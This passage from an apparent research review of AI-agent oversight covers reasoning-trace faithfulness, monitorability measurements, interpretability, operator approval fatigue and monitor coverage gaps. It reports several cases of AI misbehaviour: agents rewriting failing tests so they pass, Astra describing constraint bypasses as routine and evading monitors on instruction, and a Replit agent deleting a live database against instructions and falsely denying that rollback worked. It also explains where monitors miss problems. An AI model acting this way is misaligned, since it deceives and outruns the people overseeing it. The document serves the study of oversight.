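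A trace can be faithful without telling the operator what they need to know, and the reverse is also possible. If the AI agent writes that the old test used an outdated bank address, this may be true and may have influenced the decision. But if the trace leaves out that the program had failed the test nine times, the operator will miss the more worrying reason. The agent might also write "I'll change the test so that it passes" after its network had already determined that it would. That sentence is not strictly faithful, because it did not produce the decision, but it still gives the operator the warning they need.

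*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to its trace and then to a monitor, in which each link has its own limits. This resembles the distributed theory's idea of transactions, although the trace may lose information before any other member of the system reads it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading a trace can fail. In the payment example they might look like this.

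| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The trace lacks the information | The AI agent writes nothing about the nine failures |
| The trace is hard to understand | The AI agent records the failures in a private shorthand |
| The monitor draws the wrong conclusion | The trace describes the failures plainly, but the monitor treats the rewrite as routine |

The missing information is the hardest problem to repair, because a better monitor cannot recover something that is not in the text.

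### How researchers test a trace

Nobody can read a model's full computation and compare it with the trace, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, added mistakes to the steps, or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer without half of its trace, it probably did not need that half.

Davies and Bearman describe another kind of test, in which researchers plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions it when it demonstrably influenced the answer. For example, suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and picks option B 20 times. When researchers add a note suggesting that B is correct, the model picks B 70 times, so the note accounts for about 50 of those answers. If only 15 of the traces mention the note, they report its influence at most 15 ÷ 50 = 30% of the time. In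 the other cases, the trace may contain a sensible argument for B that could convince a reader who did not know about the note.

Planted cues are artificial, and a model can use a simple hint without much reasoning, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* studied ordinary questions without them. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives contradictory answers and supports each with a different argument. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is longer. At least one of its arguments is then a poor guide to how it chose its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

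*Lie to Me* cites a similar improvement in three reasoning models, though that study used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. It also cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the trace, so an operator cannot apply one faithfulness score to every job.

### Measurements on current models

The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, the model performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, had to determine whether a planted change had influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model had taken, or whether the result had a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor saw only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything.

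OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure that combines how often it detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. The measure's name, g-mean², refers to the square of the geometric mean, which is the product of the two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that always raises an alarm detects every real case but clears no harmless ones, so it scores zero.

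Monitors that could read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions, so traces are still useful. But Astra's traces were less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its traces more often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly so. The gap was much smaller when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

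On some tasks, a gap remained between what influenced the answers and what the trace reported. In one set of health questions, a planted change involving a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. An operator who assumes that the trace always discloses more than the final answer could therefore miss the influence by checking only the trace.

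When a coding task was impossible under its rules, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing a program into separate parts). OpenAI does not treat this as evidence of deliberate concealment, but a busy operator could still read Astra's description and see nothing to question. In separate tests, Astra was sometimes able to evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to.

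OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning its behaviour more often stays within what its developers and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor can flag only what it notices, so part of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and has to be read alongside the limits of monitoring.

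Other developers report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic's automated audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, but the scores are improving in its more powerful models. This improvement is compatible with the decline in monitorability, because a model could write fewer false reasons while writing fewer reasons altogether.

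Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators, including readability, faithfulness and how much a trace helps a monitor. They compared what the three companies publish and found that none covers all five, though each indicator has been reported by at least one company. The companies use different tests and measures, so their results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

Many operators cannot read the original trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the raw text. Anthropic could return either, but its Fable and Mythos models returned neither by default. Developers have reason to withhold traces, because competitors could train their own models on them and a trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a summary adds one more transaction, in which a detail such as the nine failed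 tests could be lost.

Training might reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models to write traces that help predict their behaviour improved monitorability across several settings, along with faithfulness. It is still unknown whether these gains would survive further training, which matters because developers continue to train models for many other purposes.

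### Asking the AI for its reasons

Reading a long trace takes time, so an operator will often just ask the AI agent why it rewrote the test. The agent will usually give a clear answer. But a model's ability to describe a method and its ability to carry it out can come from different things it has learned.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Batson and other researchers at Anthropic give a simple example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, a language model described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers found that the network had used two parallel calculations, one to estimate the total and the other to work out its last digit, and had combined the results to get 95.

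The model described a correct way to add, but not the method it had used. This need not involve any intention to deceive, because the model had learned how people explain addition from human writing and had separately learned to do sums in a way that suited its network. Someone who believed the explanation would also make bad predictions about how the model handles longer numbers, since carrying works for numbers of any length but a rough estimate may not remain accurate enough.

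Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, makes the broader argument that the part of a current AI that talks to people may be sincere but uninformed, with little control over the part that writes code. He compares it to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances that he probably believed and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases his claim on his own use of the models and one incident, and has not measured it. The analogy also suggests a cleaner division between talking and doing than the evidence establishes. Still, the addition example supports the weaker claim that an AI can give a wrong account of its own work without lying.

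Models may be able to report some of their internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a limited set of internal representations that a model can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens outside this set. If this is right, a model's stated reason is more reliable when the actual reason lies in that set, but the operator cannot tell from the answer whether it does.

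To test a model's self-knowledge directly, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity, then asked the model about its own state. The concept had not come up in the conversation, so a correct reply is hard to explain as a guess from context. Models sometimes detected and named the added concept. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials, and that less sophisticated models did much worse.

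The result was striking because the models had not been trained for this task, but they missed four out of five cases, which makes their reports a poor basis for oversight. Being able to detect an artificial disturbance also doesn't show that a model can identify why it chose to rewrite a test.

A year of further work has weakened the case that AI models can introspect. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. These could account for much of the apparent self-knowledge, and Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". The question remains open for the most promising models, because the companies that own them do not give outsiders the access such tests require. Shiller argues that researchers with access now need to show that their models are different.

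An AI agent's stated reason can still be useful because researchers can test it by rerunning the agent. If the agent's stated reason for rewriting a test is that the old one used the wrong currency, researchers can correct the currency and see whether the agent still rewrites the test. They can't do this with a vague reason, such as that the change "improved reliability", because it doesn't identify anything specific to change.

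### Translating internal activity into words

As a model works, its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the state of the computation. In principle, these could reveal influences that the model never writes down, but they are hard to turn into something a person can understand.

One approach breaks an activation into a weighted mixture of learned components, called features. A person or another AI works out what a feature represents by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. If these all concern late payments, the feature probably relates to late payments. However, the method can only describe an activation in terms of the features it has learned, and its coverage has unpredictable gaps.

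Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce ordinary sentences instead. Their method is a little like asking one person to describe a painting and another to repaint it from the description. If the copy resembles the original, the description must have contained a good deal of information about it. The method works in these steps:

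1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A second language model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a written description.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

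The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If the reconstruction error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average, the fraction explained is 0.7. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems.

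A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, because training accepts any text the reconstructor can use, whether or not it means what a human reader takes it to mean. The researchers therefore also tested the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted the difference back into activations, and added it to the model's activity. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, so the description had imperfectly captured something that influenced the line.

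The method has also explained why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The explanation is convincing because the faulty data existed independently of the descriptions.

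Other findings cannot be confirmed this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it was doing so. This matters because a model might behave differently when it believes people are testing it. Because nobody can observe that belief directly, the researchers could only check that the signs appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

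The descriptions also contain invented details. For instance, the description of a text that mentions a royal dynasty may include the false claim that the text names a particular king. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An investigator with time to compare many descriptions can allow for these errors, but an operator who receives a single sentence about an AI agent's motives may have no way to tell whether it is reliable.

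Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities over the year to December 2026. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

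Interpretability is urgent partly because written reasoning traces now provide less evidence of how a model reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Interpretability may therefore have to replace some of the lost evidence, though it currently works best as a source of leads for people to check.

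### What an untrue report does to the system

The distributed theory grew out of systems whose members signal honestly. The gas analyser might break, and the commander might misread the fire-fighter's pause, but no member produced a persuasive account of events that had not happened. Stanton and colleagues accept that transactions can carry errors, but their methods mainly record whether a piece of information is present and who is using it. If an AI agent wrongly says it rewrote a test because the test was faulty, the map will show "faulty test" as knowledge shared by the agent and the operator.

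False information is sometimes easy to notice. On flight 447, both pilots recognised within about ten seconds that they had lost the speed readings. Nothing similar alerts an operator to a false reason from an AI, because the operator has no second instrument to check it against. An operator who does not know why a test changed may investigate, but will probably move on to the next task after reading a plausible explanation.

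Several accounts that agree can make this worse. Suppose the operator thinks a stated reason is as likely to be true as false, and that the trace, its summary and the AI agent's answer to a question are each right four times out of five. If the three were independent and all supported the reason, the probability that it was true would be:

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 ÷ 0.520 = 0.98

But the summary comes from the trace, and the AI agent may base its answer on the trace too. If all three repeat one account, the probability that it is correct stays at 0.8. The operator would then be wrong one time in five while expecting to be wrong one time in 50.

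Analysts can allow for this by recording where each piece of information came from. In an EAST network, they could mark the AI agent's reasons as reports and its file changes as observations. They could then check whether any other member of the system could contradict each reason that matters. For the rewritten test, the old test results could contradict the agent's reason, provided that the agent cannot alter them. If no member could contradict a reason, analysts should record that why the agent acted is unknown to the system.

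This also complicates meta-awareness, which is knowing where to ask for information. To understand a human colleague's decision, people would naturally ask that colleague. An AI agent may not have the answer in a form it can report, but using an interpretability tool or running the agent again might supply part of it.

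## What people overseeing AI agents notice and miss

Even a true and timely report achieves nothing if the operator overlooks it. Several studies published in 2026 looked at how people oversee AI agents in practice. The people in these studies ran tests, read summaries and asked questions, but many of them did not check the part that had gone wrong.

### A lost database and a false report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and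 that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of an application, was impossible. He later found that the rollback worked.

Situation awareness had already failed before the deletion. Lemkin had given his instruction only in a conversation, and nothing prevented the agent from reaching the live database during development work. He learned of the deletion only after it had happened.

After the deletion, the system contained the fact Lemkin needed. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollback as reversing database changes. But Lemkin relied on the agent's false answer. This was a failure of meta-awareness, because he did not know which part of the system had the right information. The documentation might not have fully reassured him, since it also said that a rollback affects the "development environment", and he had lost live data, so he could only have been sure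 by trying the rollback.

Lemkin had some reason to doubt the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that he had earlier complained about invented data, overwritten code and an apology that contained half-truths, although he still liked the agent's writing and its response to ideas. An agent can be good at one job and unreliable at another, so a general impression of its quality is a poor guide to whether a particular report is true.

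Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, the remedy is to check the recovery tool directly. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it protects the data even when nobody notices a problem. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and the company's reply, and a single incident cannot show how common such failures are.

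### How experienced developers keep watch

More experienced users also rely on an agent's account of its work, though more selectively. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Sixteen used AI agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

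| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must not delete | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small parts, or wrote a key piece of code themselves | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
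| Monitoring in real time | Glanced at logs or noticed that a run was taking unusually long | Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so some started again |
| Review afterwards | Compared the old and new code, ran tests or asked another AI to judge the result | They had not written the code, and each correction meant reviewing it again |

Developers did much of this oversight before the agent started. Drafting a plan gives an operator expectations to compare with the result, much as knowing what a normal landing looks like helps a pilot notice an abnormal one. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers rarely watched the agent at work because they gave it small jobs that finished quickly.

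To save time when reviewing, developers relied on four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. They also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

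Dhanorkar and colleagues defend such shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can check everything. That is reasonable, but the interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the developers also worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews are from July and August 2025, so they may not reflect how people oversee today's agents on longer jobs.

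### A defect that passes every supplied check

An experiment can measure how many errors people miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote six short programs for each of them. Two programs were correct, two had faults that made the supplied checks fail, and two had silent defects that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

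They distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked the work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as running the program or rereading the requirements.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and repair the defect.

In the billing task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. Suppose a participant tests it with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25. The program correctly returns $40, so this test, though sensible, cannot expose the defect. If the participant instead enters an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the program still returns $40, although the correct total is zero.

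Someone who ran only the first kind of test could feel thorough and look busy while providing no effective oversight. Even the second test helps only if the person realises that $40 is wrong, repairs the program and tests it again.

The researchers had results for 71 silent defects, of which people repaired 28 (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond those supplied. The 43 failures happened at different points.

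| Where oversight failed | Defects left in place |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| They added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not repair it properly | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect in the code. No person or test result identified it, so the first condition for an adequate picture was not met. A clearer display of the existing results would not have helped these people, but a list of untested requirements might have.

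### Confidence that does not follow the results

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements. Average confidence barely changed from task to task, although some defects were much harder to find than others.

| Program's job | Silent defect | People who repaired it | Average confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
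| List who attended each class | Left out people who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treated capital and small letters as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Bill members | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

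People gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the program was ready.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative when the researchers compared them with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Part of that difference may be repair time, so a long review does not by itself show that someone was careful. Eye movements and heart signals did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

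Participants with more programming skill repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use does not seem to teach people how to check an agent's work.

They may learn more from feedback. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but were better at recognising a defect. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

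People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that a single success makes people relax.

The programs were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and little was at stake. One participant said they would have checked more carefully if the work had been important. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many defects professionals catch. The finding that people can check repeatedly without testing the right thing probably applies more widely, because an operator who has not thought of a risk has no reason to test for it.

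### The right number from the wrong method

Testing the result is not always enough either. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute, in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether AI agents can do ordinary laboratory analysis to an acceptable standard. The scientists examine the results and records afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously.

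In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. Suppose five flies move at average speeds of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres a second. The group's average is 12, the same as the third fly's. An agent that used only the third fly would get the right number by luck, and could be badly wrong with the next group.

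The laboratory's agent was lucky in this way, and its result fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps the agent had taken. Unlike the people misled by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowcharts, they already knew which steps the method required and could look for a missing one.

A numbering mismatch is harder to see. The first item in a list is number 0 in the programming language Python and number 1 in MATLAB. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible.

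The lead researcher on the project could check such graphs quickly because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should too. Passi and Singh recommend displaying a few cues like this, which an expert can use to judge whether the analysis still makes sense, instead of everything the agent does. The advice is sound, but a cue that reveals one kind of error can give false reassurance about another. For example, the lines would still alternate after a one-frame shift.

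Reading everything that AI agents write is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An average adult would need about half an hour to read them.

If scientists specified every step, they did much of the agent's thinking for it, and a success showed less about what it could do. But with few instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, and the scientists had to check those choices.

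Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people must know what it can do, observe its work, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They think developers have concentrated on intervention, by adding approval requests and stop buttons, and neglected knowledge and observation. A stop button doesn't help much if the person overseeing the agent can't tell when to press it, and that person may still be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

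These examples come from one laboratory, and the report does not give the frequency of each problem. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so although the three publications support one another, they are not independent.

### Why people approve without looking

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges approval fatigue among users, the inattention that sets in after many such requests.

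*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This does not prove they were inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. A test in which researchers planted a dangerous request is more telling.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late rates come from different people.

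The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People may be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too, because it was arguing for a new default in which an automated check reviews most actions without asking the user. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission checks. Operators learn nothing from requests they have switched off, so adding more requests can leave them knowing less.

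### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a possible cycle:

1. People approve many routine actions and begin to pay less attention.
2. They do less of the underlying work themselves, so they become worse at judging it.
3. They approve plans that sound fluent and confident without examining them.
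4. Developers treat these approvals as signs of success and use them to train the next version.
5. The next version becomes better at getting quick approval, whether or not its work is better.

Bainbridge warned that operators lose their skills, but in the last two steps the operator's inattention also changes the machine. Developers could cause this unintentionally by using approval as a measure of quality.

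Mitchell and colleagues present the cycle as a risk, and nobody has yet shown the full cycle happening. The testers' lower refusal rate late in a session fits the first step. The evidence for the second step is mainly self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The experiment with silent defects does not settle the matter, because it found that frequent users of AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching defects, and it did not follow anyone for months.

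Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The second is that better tools will solve the problem, but they reply that no display can stop people from tiring or losing skills. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that present safety rules still depend on oversight, and that training an AI on people's approval will not help if those people are no longer paying attention.

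The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and regularly doing some of the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Performance in the experiment improved after feedback, which gives some reason to think planted errors could help, provided that reviewers learn what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results to judge staff, and they leave most of the testing of their proposals to later research.

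### From approving to watching

Data from Claude Code suggest that users adapt how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops.

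Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something needs attention. On this view, the higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users are still watching the agent.

The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Much of the agent's work may need no correction, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of awareness. Only 32% of them were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, while 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, who interrupt about 9% of turns, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

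The comparison has other weaknesses. People who have completed 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default setting pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the product to suit them.

Other data suggest which parts of the work users still follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to act.

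Experienced users therefore seem to keep track fairly well of where the work is going, while giving up much of their knowledge of how the agent does it. This is often a sensible trade, because a plan is short and concerns things the user understands, whereas a request to run one command may mean little without its context. But a sound plan to bill members correctly would not show that the finished program ignored refunds, and a sound plan to average the flies' speeds would not show that the agent had measured only one fly.

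The agent can fill some of this gap by asking questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions bring the user back at a useful moment, but the agent has to recognise that it is unsure, and an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may not.

Knowledge of the subject matters more here than familiarity with the tool. In the classified sessions, each instruction from people who showed expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Passing tests could count as verification, so these successes might include defects that the tests missed.

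None of these figures directly measures what users know. Researchers could measure it by asking users SAGAT-style questions, such as which requirement nobody has tested yet. If experienced users answered as well as people who approve every step, then watching instead of approving would have reduced their awareness only a little.

Until someone does this, operators can at least match their attention to the possible harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review before anyone else sees it.

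## Dividing the monitoring among people and machines

The theory of distributed situation awareness suggests that an operator with limited attention does not need to follow everything an AI agent does if other members of the system follow the rest and pass on what matters. The extra member is usually a monitor, an automated system that watches the agent's work and reports to people.

### What a monitor sees and reports

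*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews the actions another takes and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both monitors that can block an action before it happens and monitors that read the record afterwards. A blocking monitor has to judge each step quickly, while a later review can consider the whole session but may come too late to prevent damage.

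Suppose a monitor reads the log of the AI agent that is repairing the double charges, and finds nine failed tests followed by an edit to the test file. A good alert would state that the agent changed the test after nine failures, point to the log entries, and include the question of whether the new test still detects a double charge. If the alert read only "suspicious edit", the operator would have to search the log. The alert also has to go to somebody who knows the payment program, because only they could judge the new test. A security team could handle an alert about whether the agent had opened a forbidden file.

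The operator also needs meta-awareness of the monitor, because its silence may mean that nothing went wrong, that it missed the problem, or that no monitor was reading that agent's work. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimate covers models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. If a monitor caught 80% of the problems in the traffic it read, the whole system would catch 60% of all problems at the lower estimate (0.75 × 80%) and about 75% at the upper (0.94 × 80%). This assumes that problems are equally common in the unread traffic, which can be checked only by reading some of it.

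*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) argues that outsiders should test a company's claims about its monitors from inside the company, including claims about what the monitors cover, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can themselves be trusted. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so operators may need to reassess with each new model what their monitors can catch.

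### Finding choices the user never heard about

An AI agent can make a choice that looks harmless but changes what the result means. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find such choices and point to the evidence. The benchmark is built from software work and has three parts with 100 cases each.

| Part | How the researchers made the cases | What the monitor has to find |
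|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing 100 programs, and left the programs alone | Important behaviour that the remaining instructions do not mention |
| SilentSwap | Made five changes to each program that contradicted its documents but passed its existing tests | What changed, and which code is responsible |
| FeedbackTrace | Took real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something, and cut the record before the objection | The choice that the user should have had a chance to confirm |

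In SilentSwap, for example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning. Each change had to pass the old tests and fail a new one written to expose it, so these cases resemble the silent defects that people often missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In one FeedbackTrace example, an agent's cleanup would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. Human reviewers checked the answer keys and agreed on 92% to 94% of them.

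Eight models acted as monitors. Each worked once from the raw material and once with a tool that sorts the evidence into linked groups, such as a user's request with the actions and responses that followed it. The tool uses no AI. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the score measures | Raw material, lowest to highest model | With sorted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
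| SilentSwap: responsible code located | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| SilentSwap: change understood | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: right evidence cited | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| FeedbackTrace: right choice identified | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Sorting the evidence helped monitors find the relevant material more than it helped them understand it. Monitors also did worse when they had more to read, as in long sessions, where operators most need help. Given raw material, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42% of the longest third.

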